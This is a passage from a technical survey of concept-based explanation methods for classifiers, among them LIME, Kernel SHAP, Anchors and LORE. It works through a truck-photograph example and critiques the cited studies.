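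Ribeiro and colleagues warned that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggested estimating the fit on the samples and showing the estimate to the user. In this example, the surrogate's r² of 0.93 would be reassuring. It is high because most of the variation in the table comes from the truck, whose effect the surrogate gets roughly right.

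The width σ also affects the scores. Suppose D² is the number of objects painted over and σ is 1. A picture that lacks one object counts 37% as much as the original, and the blank picture counts 5% as much. The scores become 0.685 for the truck, 0.165 for the house and 0.129 for the grass. As σ approaches zero, they approach 0.70, 0.10 and 0.05, which are the effects of removing one object from the full photograph. The background looks almost irrelevant in such a narrow neighbourhood because pictures that lack both the house and the grass hardly count.

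### Shapley values

Kernel SHAP's scores are based on the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a group's payoff among its members. Here the members are concepts and the payoff is the model's output. If the objects are added to the blank picture one at a time, an object's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding it raises the probability, over all possible orders.

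Three objects have six orders. The truck comes first in two of them and raises the probability by 0.35. It comes straight after the house in one order (0.75), straight after the grass in one (0.70), and last in two (0.70). Its Shapley value is therefore

(2 × 0.35 + 0.75 + 0.70 + 2 × 0.70) / 6 ≈ 0.592.

For d concepts, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

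The sum runs over every set S of concepts that leaves out i, |S| is the number of concepts in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when only those concepts are on. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The house gets 0.142 and the grass 0.117. Together with the truck's 0.592, they sum to 0.85, the difference between the model's outputs for the full photograph (0.90) and the blank one (0.05).

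*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) lists four conditions that only the Shapley value meets together:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the total payoff.
- Symmetry: two members that contribute equally to every group get equal values.
- Dummy player: a member that never changes the payoff gets zero.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two others, so are its values.

Lundberg and Lee derived the same values from slightly different conditions, including consistency. Under this condition, a concept's score must not fall if the model changes so that the concept contributes at least as much as before in every setting. They show that LIME's usual weights can violate consistency or fail to reproduce the model's output for the original input. The equal-weight fit reproduced the 0.90 only by coincidence, and it predicts an impossible probability of −0.05 for the blank picture.

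Kernel SHAP gets Shapley values out of LIME's own regression. It drops Ω(g) and replaces LIME's π(b) with

π(b) = (d − 1) / [N(k) × k × (d − k)],

where k is the number of concepts that are on and N(k) is the number of vectors with exactly k ones. If k is 0 or d, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly when all concepts are off and when all are on. Lundberg and Lee suggest using these two constraints to eliminate two unknowns before fitting. According to *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024), programs can also replace infinity with a large constant such as a million.

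With three concepts, the formula gives the other six rows a weight of 1/3 each, so in the truck example Kernel SHAP differs from the equal-weight fit only in matching the blank and the full picture exactly. With ten concepts, a vector with one or nine concepts on gets 70 times the weight of a vector with five on. A picture with one object left gets the same weight as a picture with one object missing, whereas LIME gives more weight to inputs close to the original. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that choosing between the two kinds of weights significantly changes how a method divides the credit for non-linear effects.

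| Weighting | Truck | House | Grass | Constant | Prediction for the truck alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rows equal | 0.625 | 0.175 | 0.150 | −0.050 | 0.575 |
| LIME, σ = 1 | 0.685 | 0.165 | 0.129 | −0.065 | 0.620 |
| LIME, σ close to 0 | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.750 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.592 | 0.142 | 0.117 | 0.050 | 0.642 |

All four predictions for the truck alone are well above the classifier's 0.40, and Kernel SHAP's prediction is worse than the equal-weight fit's. The four conditions concern how to divide the total fairly and don't guarantee good predictions for pictures with only some of the concepts painted over. The scores also understate the background's effect. The Shapley values of the house and the grass sum to 0.26, but painting over both lowered the probability by 0.50.

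### What a score means when the unit is a concept

A score of 0.142 for the house means that, in the pictures the program made, showing the house instead of a grey patch raised the probability of "pickup" by 0.142 on average. Similarly, if "the plot is gripping" scores 0.2 in the explanation of a film review, the classifier's probability of "positive" was about 0.2 higher, on average, for texts written to include that concept than for texts written without it. The score does not measure how much of the original review is about the plot or how warmly the reviewer praises it.

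*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that Kernel SHAP's correctness depends on the value function, which sets the model's output when some features are missing. Lundberg and Lee defined this output as the average prediction over inputs that share the features still present. A 0 in their vectors therefore means the feature is unknown, whereas in a lifted method it means the concept is absent.

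This changes the base value φ₀, which is added to the scores to give the model's output. For Lundberg and Lee, φ₀ is the model's average prediction. After the lift, it is the model's output for an input with none of the listed concepts, such as the plain grey picture.

A black or grey image can be a poor baseline. *LCE* (2024) describes a concept-based explainer for ultrasound images and a classifier that diagnosed a completely black image as benign with 96% probability. Benign tumours look rather like black blocks. If the classifier gave a real image of a benign tumour a probability of 0.98, the Shapley values of all its concepts would sum to the difference, 0.02, and the tumour could score close to zero.

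### Explain Any Concept's stand-in for the classifier

EAC also computes Shapley values for SAM's segments, but it runs most of the calculation on a substitute for the classifier. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Explain Any Concept*, use 50,000 samples per explanation, which would be slow with a large network. They therefore train a small model for each picture:

f′(b) = f_fc(h(b)).

Here f_fc is a frozen copy of the classifier's last layer, and h is a small network that turns a concept vector into the features that layer takes as input. To train h, the program masks random sets of segments, records the classifier's probabilities for each masked picture, and adjusts h until f′ gives similar probabilities. It then uses f′ for all 50,000 samples.

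LIME takes its scores directly from the weights of its surrogate. EAC's surrogate only supplies the outputs for the Shapley calculation, so it can be more complex. Sun and colleagues argue that a linear model is not expressive enough and that reusing the last layer should imitate the original model more closely. The gain may be limited, because they describe h as a simple linear network. If h is linear, the log-odds between any two labels are a weighted sum of the concepts, and the only nonlinearity comes from converting the last layer's scores into probabilities. Such a model would probably also struggle when a truck prediction needs either a house or grass.

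EAC needs the classifier's weights to copy its last layer, although Sun and colleagues present the method as model-agnostic. Users of a closed model would have to run the Shapley calculation on the model itself. *LCE* does this even though its classifier is open. It keeps EAC's Shapley scoring but drops the surrogate, on the grounds that a surrogate makes the explanation less faithful. For ten concepts, exact Shapley values take 1,024 queries, far fewer than EAC's 50,000 samples.

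EAC estimates a segment's Shapley value by drawing sets of the other segments and averaging how much the segment adds to each. It must draw every set size with equal probability. Drawing every set with equal probability would instead give the weights of the equal-weight fit, where the truck's weight is 0.625 rather than 0.592.

For display, EAC selects the set of segments with the highest total score and masks the rest of the picture. Taken literally, this rule keeps every segment with a positive score. In the truck example, it would keep all three objects, so the user would see the original photograph.

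*Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) reduces scoring time without copying any part of the classifier. It measures how a segment's effect changes when only its neighbours are removed, where neighbours are segments that touch it or belong to the same concept. The shortcut works if distant segments of different concepts don't affect each other's contribution. This may not hold for a classifier that recognises a scene from objects in opposite corners.

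### ConceptLIME, SCLIME and CAVLI

ConceptLIME adapts LIME more directly. Tan, Huang and Yao (2024) introduced it for image classification in *A Concept-Based Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation Approach for Deep Neural Networks*, replacing superpixels with concepts. *A Faithful and Stable Explanation Method for Image Classification* (2025) argues that this solves only part of LIME's problems and presents a successor, Stable Concept-based LIME (SCLIME).

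SCLIME finds concepts without annotated datasets and samples differently from LIME. LIME draws samples both near the original picture and far from it, then gives the distant ones little weight. SCLIME uses rejection sampling, drawing candidates and keeping only those close to the original.

Drawing samples nearby can make scores more stable because it avoids the loss of effective sample size that weighting causes. For example, suppose a program switches each of ten concepts on or off at random, D² is the number switched off, and σ is 1. By a standard formula for effective sample size, 1,000 weighted samples are then equivalent to about 144 equally weighted ones.

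The drawback is the same as with a very small σ. For the truck photograph, the scores would be steady but would not show that the classifier's output depends on a background being present.

*CAVLI* (Shukla, Bharati and Turk) estimates how much one prediction depends on a concept that the user names in advance and illustrates with example pictures. It combines LIME with TCAV, an earlier method that measures how sensitive a network's class score is to a direction in its activations.

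1. CAVLI trains a linear classifier to tell the activations of the example pictures from those of other pictures. This gives a direction that stands for the concept, such as stripes.
2. It cuts the picture into superpixels and makes masked copies, as LIME does.
3. For each copy, it records the network's output for the class and the sensitivity of that output to the concept's direction.
4. It fits two LIME surrogates to the same copies. The weights of one show which superpixels affect the output, and those of the other show which superpixels affect the sensitivity to the concept.
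5. It computes the correlation between the two sets of weights and multiplies it by the concept sensitivity of the original picture.

CAVLI produces the Concept Dependency Score. It can handle stripes, which SAM can't separate from the zebra, but it needs the network's activations and gradients, and someone has to choose the concept.

The correlation in the score ignores the size of the weights, so two sets of weights can correlate perfectly even if the superpixels barely affect the prediction. Also, if both of the score's factors are negative, their product is positive and looks like a sign of dependence.

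Shukla and colleagues tested CAVLI on 100 zebra pictures with each of three networks. They write that stripes scored highest for GoogleNet and ResNet, while InceptionNet relied more on grassland. In their table, however, grassland has the higher average with GoogleNet (0.26, against 0.17 for stripes) and ResNet (0.26 against 0.23), and stripes have the higher average with InceptionNet (0.45 against 0.21). TCAV ranked stripes first for all three networks. If the table is right, CAVLI and TCAV agree on the most important concept only for InceptionNet, which weakens the claim that they follow a similar trend.

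### When a concept is missing from the list

If SAM had not found the grass in the truck photograph, the program would never have painted over it, and the table would have only four rows.

| Truck | House | Probability of "pickup", with the grass always there |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0.90 |
| On | Off | 0.80 |
| Off | On | 0.20 |
| Off | Off | 0.10 |

The truck now adds exactly 0.70 and the house 0.10, whatever else is in the picture. LIME and Kernel SHAP both return these values with a constant of 0.10, and the surrogate fits every row perfectly. The explanation looks better than the one based on all three objects, but it doesn't show that the classifier needs a background. The scores still add up to the model's output because Kernel SHAP's efficiency condition holds for any list of concepts, even an incomplete one.

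Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a way to measure whether a list is complete. They split a network into an early part, which turns an input into activations, and a late part, which turns activations into a prediction. They then score each input on every concept, discard everything else, and train a small network to rebuild activations from the concept scores alone. The late part makes its predictions from the rebuilt activations. The completeness score is

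η = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the full network − accuracy of guessing).

If the full network has 90% accuracy, guessing has 10%, and the concepts allow 70%, the score is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that users should label more concepts that may be relevant if the score is low.

Leaving out one concept can reduce the score to zero. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of m concepts are present, where each concept appears independently in half of the inputs. All but one of the concepts together predict the output no better than chance. LIME would do badly here even with all m concepts, because a fit that weights all samples equally would give every concept a coefficient of zero.

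ConceptSHAP, which Yeh and colleagues introduce in the same paper, divides the completeness score among the concepts by their Shapley values. It uses the formula given earlier, with the completeness of the set S as the payoff v(S). In the odd-number example, only the full set has nonzero completeness, so each concept gets 1/m.

ConceptSHAP scores a concept by how much knowing it helps to recover the network's predictions across a dataset or for one class, whereas Kernel SHAP scores the effect of removing the concept from one input. ConceptSHAP also needs the network's activations, and *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) notes that training a second network to rebuild them can take a long time.

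The same paper shows that in a simple case the completeness calculation needs only the model's outputs. If a concept is either present or absent and the model gives one of two labels, the main term of the completeness score equals the accuracy of the best guess at the model's label from the concept alone. Suppose half of a set of reviews praise the acting, and a classifier labels 90% of those positive but only 30% of the others. The best guess is "positive" for reviews that praise the acting and "negative" for the rest, which is right for 90% of the first half and 70% of the second, or 80% overall. A user of a closed model could do this calculation, given enough reviews and a reliable judgement of which ones praise the acting.

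In September 2026, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, derived bounds on how much a list of concepts can miss. They also split the network into two parts and rebuild the activations from the concepts. They define three errors, each an average over many inputs:

- The reconstruction error is the difference between the rebuilt activations and the real ones.
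- The fidelity error is the difference between the network's output and its output from the rebuilt activations.
- The model completeness error is the smallest error that any function of the concepts could achieve in predicting the network's output.

They prove that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error,

where L is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the activations change. If L is 2 and the reconstruction error is 0.03, some function of the concepts can predict the output with an average error of at most 0.06. The left inequality holds because the rebuilt network is itself one such function, so the best one can't do worse.

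Kůr and colleagues consider separately whether the individual scores add up to the output. The error in that sum is at most the fidelity error plus an additivity error, and the additivity error is zero if the path from the concepts to the output is linear. In that case, three common ways of scoring a concept give the same result: adding it to an empty input, removing it from the full input, and multiplying its value by the gradient.

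These bounds don't apply to a black box, because its activations aren't visible and so can't be reconstructed. The completeness error alone could be estimated from outputs, but not from a lifted method's own samples. If the program masks objects, the concept vector determines the whole picture, so the error on those pictures is zero by construction. This is why the truck and the house fitted so well without the grass. A fair estimate needs test pictures in which things outside the concept list also change.

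UnCLE's faithfulness held up better than that of other concept-based methods when concepts were removed at random. Liu and colleagues ran this test on YOLOv8 with ImageNet pictures and show the result only as a curve. They don't specify whether the test pictures still varied the removed objects. If those objects stayed in place, removing them from the list may have barely reduced faithfulness, as with the grass. Random removal is also a mild test, because many of SAM's segments probably have no effect on the label. Removing the concepts with the highest scores would be a harder test.

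### When concepts overlap

Suppose a classifier starts at a 0.1 probability that a film review is positive, then adds 0.4 if the review praises the performances and 0.3 if it praises the soundtrack. If the extractor lists "the acting is convincing" and "the soundtrack is good", Kernel SHAP assigns them scores of 0.4 and 0.3.

Now suppose the extractor adds "the characters are believable", and the classifier treats either remark as praise for the performances. Whichever of the two comes first in an order gets the 0.4 and the other gets nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.2. The soundtrack still has 0.3 and moves to the top of the list, although the classifier hasn't changed. LIME with a very narrow neighbourhood does worse, giving both remarks zero because removing only one of them doesn't change the classifier's output.

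A lifted method draws the zeros and ones itself, so it can vary two concepts independently even if they nearly always occur together in ordinary data. This avoids the unstable weights that correlated variables cause in regression. The difficulty comes at the next step, when a language model has to write a review that combines the concepts in an unusual way, such as one that describes convincing acting but unbelievable characters.

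*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes a related problem in concept bottleneck models such as TBM, which assume that concepts are independent of one another. Sinha and Zhang say this assumption may be reasonable for visible properties such as colour but is harder to defend for more semantic concepts. Several remedies they survey arrange concepts in a hierarchy, much as DSEG-LIME does with SAM's masks.

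*LCE* uses a simpler filter that discards the smaller of two masks if they overlap by more than 90%. This removes near-duplicates, but it might also remove a part that lies entirely inside a larger object, such as a car's door. Texts have no pixels to compare, so a filter for topics would have to use a language model to detect descriptions that mean the same thing.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of overlapping concepts by adding one correlated concept to UnCLE's list when explaining BERT on film reviews. The explanations' accuracy at predicting whether BERT would keep its label fell from 92.6% to 91.9%. They conclude that UnCLE is robust to correlated concepts. However, they tested only one added concept, one classifier and one dataset, and they don't report how strong the correlation was or how much the accuracy varies between runs. A list with several overlapping concepts, like some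 of those GPT-4 produced for TBM, might lower accuracy more.

The accuracy also measures UnCLE's unified explanation, which combines attributions with rules, rather than LIME or Kernel SHAP alone. And it wouldn't reveal the change in ranking in the film example, because two scores of 0.2 predict the same total as a single score of 0.4 whenever both remarks are present or both are absent. A more direct test would compare the scores before and after adding a near-duplicate, and check whether the pair's total matches the original score and whether the other concepts' scores stay the same.

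## Rules and counterfactuals over concepts with Anchors and LORE

In the truck example, every set of scores led to the wrong prediction that the classifier would label the truck alone "pickup". The classifier gives that label only when the truck appears with the house or the grass. The fitted sums did not capture this condition, but rules can express it directly. Anchors returns a sufficient condition for the prediction, and LORE adds counterfactual rules about what would change it.

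### Precision and coverage

A rule is useful if it is nearly always right and applies to many inputs. Let A(z) be 1 if the input z meets every condition in rule A, and 0 otherwise. If x is the original input, f(z) is the label that the black box gives z, and z comes from the neighbourhood, then

coverage(A) = P(A(z) = 1)

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that A(z) = 1).

Liu and colleagues use these definitions for both methods. For a counterfactual rule, precision is the share of covered inputs that get the new label named in the rule.

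With all eight rows of the truck table equally likely, the possible rules compare as follows.

| Concepts that must be present | Coverage | Precision for "pickup" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 37.5% |
| Truck | 50% | 75% |
| House | 50% | 50% |
| Grass | 50% | 50% |
| Truck and house | 25% | 100% |
| Truck and grass | 25% | 100% |
| House and grass | 25% | 50% |
| All three | 12.5% | 100% |

Four of the eight pictures contain the truck, and the classifier labels three of those four "pickup", so the rule's precision is 75%. Adding the house to the rule excludes the picture of the truck alone, which raises the precision to 100% but halves the coverage.

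If the program switches each concept on in half of the samples, independently of the others, a rule with k concepts covers 1/2ᵏ of the samples. Coverage then depends only on the rule's length. For example, a rule with only the concept "plot" and a rule with only the concept "soundtrack" both cover 50% of the samples, even if most real film reviews discuss the plot and few mention the soundtrack.

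### How Anchors finds a rule

Anchors looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision is above a threshold τ, which the user sets, for example at 95%. It builds rules from the bottom up:

1. It starts with the empty rule, which covers every sample, and makes one candidate rule for each concept.
2. It estimates the precision of the candidates. To test "truck", for example, it keeps the truck in every sample, switches the other concepts on or off at random, and counts how often the label stays the same.
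3. If it is confident that the best candidate's precision is above τ, it stops and returns that rule.
4. Otherwise it adds one more concept to the best candidates and goes back to step two.

Ribeiro and colleagues recommend keeping several candidate rules at each length, because the most precise short rule doesn't always lead to the best longer one. If more than one candidate meets the precision threshold, Anchors returns the one with the highest coverage.

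In the truck example, "truck" is the best rule with one concept, but its precision of 75% is too low. Both of its extensions reach 100% precision and have the same coverage, so chance or the order in which the program tests them determines which one Anchors returns.

Most of the work is in step two, because the program doesn't know the precisions and has to estimate them from samples. Testing every candidate equally often would waste queries on rules that are clearly bad. Anchors therefore uses KL-LUCB, a procedure that Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan published in 2013 for finding the best of several options with few trials. For a candidate with an observed precision p after n samples, KL-LUCB treats every value q as still possible if

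n × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))] ≤ β.

The term in square brackets measures how poorly a true precision of q would fit the observed p. β sets how much confidence the user requires and grows slowly during the search. In each round, the program samples the current leader and the rival whose precision could be highest. It stops when the rival can't be better than the leader by more than a small tolerance.

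Suppose β stays at 3, and the program has drawn 20 samples each for "truck" and "house", with observed precisions of 75% and 50%. The true precision could still be anywhere from 48% to 93% for the truck and from 25% to 75% for the house, so the house might be better. If the observed precisions are the same after 100 samples each, the truck's range starts at 64% and the house's ends at 62%, so the program can choose the truck. It would have ruled out a much worse candidate after fewer samples.

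Confirming a rule also takes samples. With β set to 3, the program needs 59 in a row with the original label before it can exclude a precision below 95%.

### Anchors when every sample is a rendering

Rendering a sample takes longer than masking words, so KL-LUCB's sample efficiency matters more when Anchors is applied to concepts. A program can also save work by reusing samples. If a picture drawn to test "truck" happens to include the house, it is also a valid sample for "truck and house".

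Such savings may explain how lifted Anchors used only 71 pictures per explanation, as Liu and colleagues report in the 2026 version. Without reuse, 71 samples would leave few for comparing rules before confirming one at the example's confidence level. The program may also have used a looser setting.

With ten binary concepts and a mapping that always renders a given vector the same way, a program can test a rule on every vector it covers instead of sampling. A rule that fixes two concepts covers only 2⁸ = 256 vectors. For text, a language model can word the same vector in different ways, so precision is also an average over those wordings.

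An anchor in the original method, such as {"not", "bad"}, fixes words in the user's sentence. A lifted anchor, such as "the characters are believable", covers any text the language model writes to express that concept.

Rendering errors can make a rule longer than necessary. Liu and colleagues found that 94.7% of their rewrites met the request on the worst of the four text datasets. If every failed rewrite also changed the label, a rule with perfect precision would appear to have 94.7% precision and miss a threshold of 95%. Anchors would then add another concept that the black box doesn't require. This is the worst case, since many failed rewrites will probably leave the label unchanged.

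### How LORE finds a rule and its counterfactuals

Guidotti and colleagues criticise random neighbourhoods, such as LIME's, for ignoring how often each decision occurs in them. Suppose only one changed input in a hundred gets a different decision. A simple model can then be right 99% of the time by always predicting the original decision, and it will contain nothing from which to derive a counterfactual. LORE therefore generates a neighbourhood in which the two decisions are about equally common:

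1. A genetic algorithm searches for inputs that are close to x and get the same decision.
2. A separate run searches for equally many inputs that are close to x and get the other decision.
3. LORE combines the two groups and fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a decision.
4. The answers for x lead to one end point, or leaf. The conditions on the way there form the factual rule.
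5. LORE looks at the leaves with the other decision and counts how many of their conditions x fails. It returns the paths with the fewest failed conditions as counterfactual rules.

The genetic algorithm improves a group of candidates over ten generations. In each generation it favours the best ones, exchanges values between pairs with a probability of 0.5, and changes values at random with a probability of 0.2. A candidate gets one point for having the required decision and up to one more for being close to x, but loses a point if it is identical to x.

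For concept vectors, distance can be the share of concepts that changed. In the search for pictures that the classifier doesn't label "pickup", the house and grass without the truck score 1 + 2/3 because one of the three concepts changed. The truck alone scores 1 + 1/3 because two changed. The search therefore favours pictures just across the boundary between the two decisions, where the tree needs the most detail.

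Each score depends on the black box's decision, so a lifted version has to render the candidates in every generation. In the 2024 version, Liu and colleagues ran LORE for five generations instead of ten, with and without the lift. For short lists of objects, a full table could replace the genetic search. For text, the same vector may produce two reviews with different labels, and the tree can't separate them because it takes only the vectors as input.

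Guidotti and colleagues require LORE's rules to be consistent with a decision tree, which may imitate the black box imperfectly. Anchors instead tests its rules on the black box itself. A user can check a counterfactual by rendering it as an image and querying the black box once, but one image can't confirm a rule that covers many images.

They also object that Anchors requires users to choose a precision threshold, while LORE does not. However, the threshold gives users some control over the kind of error they get. Someone deciding whether a medical classifier is safe may prefer a narrow rule with 99% precision to a broad one with 80%.

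### The tree for the truck photograph

A tree fitted to all eight rows splits first on whether the truck is present, because the classifier never predicts "pickup" without it. If the truck is present, the tree splits next on the house, and if the house is missing, on the grass.

| Path through the tree | Rows | Prediction | Conditions that the original photograph fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, house | 111, 110 | pickup | 0 |
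| Truck, no house, grass | 101 | pickup | 1 |
| Truck, no house, no grass | 100 | not pickup | 2 |
| No truck | 011, 010, 001, 000 | not pickup | 1 |

The original photograph follows the path "truck, house", so the factual rule is that a picture with the truck and the house gets the label "pickup". The tree also contains two counterfactuals: removing the truck, or keeping the truck and removing both the house and the grass.

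The scores ranked the truck far above the house and the grass, so a reader could easily conclude that the background hardly matters. The rule shows that the truck alone isn't enough for the prediction. The second counterfactual shows that the house isn't essential, because removing it changes the prediction only if the grass is removed too. Together, the rule and the counterfactuals describe the classifier's behaviour in all eight rows, which none of the sets of scores did.

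LORE keeps only the counterfactuals with the fewest changes, which would remove the more useful of the two here. Removing the truck takes one change and removing the background takes two, so step five keeps only the first. The first is less useful because few people would be surprised that a picture without a truck isn't labelled "pickup". For concepts, it may be better to return every minimal counterfactual, meaning every one in which no change is superfluous, even if some require more changes than others.

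Rules also leave out information that scores contain, since probabilities of 0.51 and 0.90 both become the same label. In the truck example, the truck alone had a probability of 0.40, below the classifier's threshold of 0.5. If the threshold were 0.35, "truck" would be a perfect rule by itself and the background would disappear from the explanation. The scores would not change, because they are based on the probabilities.

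### A real photograph of a pickup

In the 2024 version, Liu and colleagues compare all four kinds of rule on a real photograph that a classifier labels "pickup". The photograph also shows a truck, a house and grass.

| Method | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Anchors on superpixels | Parts of the truck and the house guarantee "pickup" |
| Anchors on concepts | The truck guarantees "pickup" |
| LORE on superpixels | Masking some grass, the house and the truck's side window changes the label to "half track" |
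| LORE on concepts | Masking the truck changes the label to "bison" |

Liu and colleagues find the lifted explanations easier to understand, which seems right. They also conclude from the lifted anchor that the model predicts "pickup" exactly because it detects the truck. The rule supports only the weaker claim that the whole truck was enough for that prediction in nearly all the sampled pictures. The two anchors are compatible, since the whole truck may be enough by itself even if parts of it are enough only together with the house. But only the superpixel anchor shows that the classifier can predict "pickup" without the whole truck.

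The two counterfactuals differ in a similar way. Without the window and some of the surroundings, the classifier still detects a vehicle, but it predicts a half track, which is a military vehicle with wheels at the front and tracks at the back. This counterfactual is awkward to read, but it hints at which details separate one kind of vehicle from another. Masking the truck gives a simpler counterfactual, which mainly confirms that the classifier relies on the truck itself.

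The label "bison" is odd for a picture of a house and some grass. ConLUX masked objects the same way as the original methods, so the edited photograph probably had a large truck-shaped patch in a field. The classifier may have identified this patch as an animal.

### Finding every minimal set

Anchors returns one rule, although the truck photograph has two equally good ones. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, try to list all of them. They define two kinds of set:

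- A concept-based abductive explanation (ConAXp) is a set of concepts that keeps the prediction the same whichever of the other concepts a program erases. No smaller part of the set does this.
- A concept-based contrastive explanation (ConCXp) is a set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction. Again, no smaller part of the set does this.

For the truck photograph, the ConAXps are {truck, house} and {truck, grass}, and the ConCXps are {truck} and {house, grass}. Every ConAXp shares a concept with every ConCXp. If a pair had no concept in common, erasing the ConCXp would leave the ConAXp intact. The prediction would then have to change because the ConCXp was erased and stay the same because the ConAXp remained, which is impossible.

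One of their algorithms, XpEnum, uses this overlap to find both kinds together. On the truck photograph it could run as follows:

1. It tries keeping nothing. A grey picture isn't "pickup", so erasing all three concepts changes the prediction. It shrinks this set as far as possible and arrives at {house, grass}.
2. Any sufficient set must now include the house or the grass. It tries the house alone, which fails, so erasing the truck and the grass changes the prediction. Shrinking this set gives {truck}.
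3. Any sufficient set must now include the truck as well. It tries {truck, house} and then {truck, grass}, and both succeed.
4. No other candidates are left, so both lists are complete.

XpEnum relies on the assumption that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original label. This lets a program confirm {truck, house} by testing only the case in which all the remaining concepts are missing, rather than every combination of them. The truck table satisfies the assumption, and Canizales and colleagues offer evidence that their image models do too. Film reviews probably don't, because a positive review can still complain about the soundtrack, and adding that complaint to a shortened version could turn a positive prediction negative.

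The method isn't suitable for closed models, because it erases concepts from a network's activations instead of from the picture. It represents a concept as a direction in the activations of CLIP, which it gets by running captions about the concept through CLIP's text encoder. A linear map connects CLIP's activations with those of the explained network. To erase concepts from an image's activations z, the method Canizales and colleagues propose computes

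r = z − CG⁺(Cᵀz − t).

The columns of C are the concept directions, and Cᵀz gives the image's current score on each. The list t contains the desired scores, which are 0 for erased concepts and unchanged for the others. G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of CᵀC, a substitute for the inverse that exists for any matrix. r has the desired scores, as far as the overlap between directions allows, and differs from z as little as possible.

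Because nothing has to be rendered, the researchers could use vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts, far more than the ten in ConLUX. They applied the method to groups of images that a network classified the same way, such as cars it classified correctly. For the cars, their most thorough search found an average of 548 ConAXps and 1,602 ConCXps per image with ResNet18. For satellite pictures of lakes that VGG19 labelled "pasture", it found over 10,000 ConAXps per image.

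No one can read so many explanations, but in most of the groups studied, ten or fewer were enough to account for every image. Sets of one or two concepts tended to apply to more images than longer sets. A lifted method with ten concepts has the same problem on a smaller scale, since ten concepts can form at most 252 sets without one containing another. Still, an anchor may be one of many valid explanations, and a user who sees only one could easily assume its concepts are necessary.

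Some of the most widely applicable explanations named strange concepts. For CLIP's classification of satellite pictures as annual crops, one sufficient set was just "fairy" and another just "coal". For ships, one combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". Canizales and colleagues use such cases to detect reliance on irrelevant features, which may be right for water in pictures of ships but is less convincing for "fairy" in satellite pictures. The direction derived from the captions probably overlaps with some other property of the images. Canizales and colleagues acknowledge a similar doubt about VGG19, whose many implausible explanations may come from the linear maps. With a lifted method, a user could see what had changed in the edited picture, but edited activations can't be viewed this way.

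In the experiments, one of the three erasure techniques altered the activations enough to change many of VGG19's predictions, even with every concept switched on. Canizales and colleagues dropped that technique for VGG19, and in the remaining experiments they used only images whose prediction stayed the same with every concept on. Lifted methods need the same check, because if c(1, …, 1) gets a different label from x, no rule about the rendered inputs explains the original prediction.

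### Counterfactuals that add and rearrange concepts

A lifted method lists only concepts that the original input contains, so LORE can only suggest removals. It might find that removing the oven would stop the model from labeling a scene "kitchen", but not that adding a bed would change the label to "bedroom". It also can't describe how concepts are arranged, such as whether a person is riding a bicycle or standing next to it.

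*U-CECE* (Dimitriou, Chaidos and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find conceptual counterfactuals without access to the model's internals. Users can choose between three levels of detail. At the simplest level, an image is a set of concepts, such as {person, bicycle}. At the middle level, it is a set of sets of concepts, which captures simple relations. At the most detailed level, it is a graph, with concepts as points and relations as lines between them.

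At the most detailed level, a counterfactual is a graph with a different label that can be reached in few edits, each of which adds, deletes or replaces a point or a line. The smallest number of edits needed is the graph edit distance. In the bicycle example, replacing "next to" with "riding" is one edit, while the simple sets would be identical. Computing this distance exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on all large graphs. U-CECE instead trains neural networks to find close matches, either with examples of correct distances or, for larger collections, without them.

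In surveys, people judged the retrieved counterfactuals to be equivalent in meaning to those with the smallest exact distance, and often preferred them. This supports the shortcut, but it doesn't show that the listed edits caused the change of label. Two photographs whose graphs differ only in "riding" may also differ in lighting, angle and background, and any of these could have changed the label. LORE's edited pictures control for such differences better, since everything outside the mask stays nearly the same. A retrieved photograph, however, is a natural input with no holes or generated patches.

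The methods therefore suit different users. ConAXps and ConCXps are for people who have access to the network and want all the concept combinations that matter for a group of images. U-CECE works with closed models and can express additions and relations, but needs a collection of images with known concepts. Lifted Anchors and LORE need only the input and some pretrained models, and return a few rules about changes to that input.

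### The neighbourhood behind the numbers

A rule's precision depends on both the classifier and how the program draws its samples. The precision of "truck" was 75% when each concept was present in half of the pictures. If the program keeps each concept with a probability of 90%, both the house and the grass are missing in only 1% of the pictures. The precision of "truck" then rises to 99%, its coverage rises to 90%, and Anchors stops there. A user would read that the truck is enough, although the classifier still rejects a picture that contains only the truck.

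LORE's balancing has a milder effect of the same kind. If the three "pickup" rows make up half of the samples and the other five rows make up the rest, "truck" has a precision of 83%. Guidotti and colleagues balance the samples so that the tree learns both decisions, and the distortion is harmless for that purpose. But precision measured on these samples isn't comparable with precision measured on Anchors' samples.

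The pictures also all show the same truck in front of the same house. The program tested the rule that "a truck and a house" guarantee "pickup" only on this truck, but the wording makes it sound like a rule about trucks in general. Readers can more easily apply a rule too widely when its concepts have natural names than when it refers to "patch 17 and patch 23."

### Changes that cannot happen

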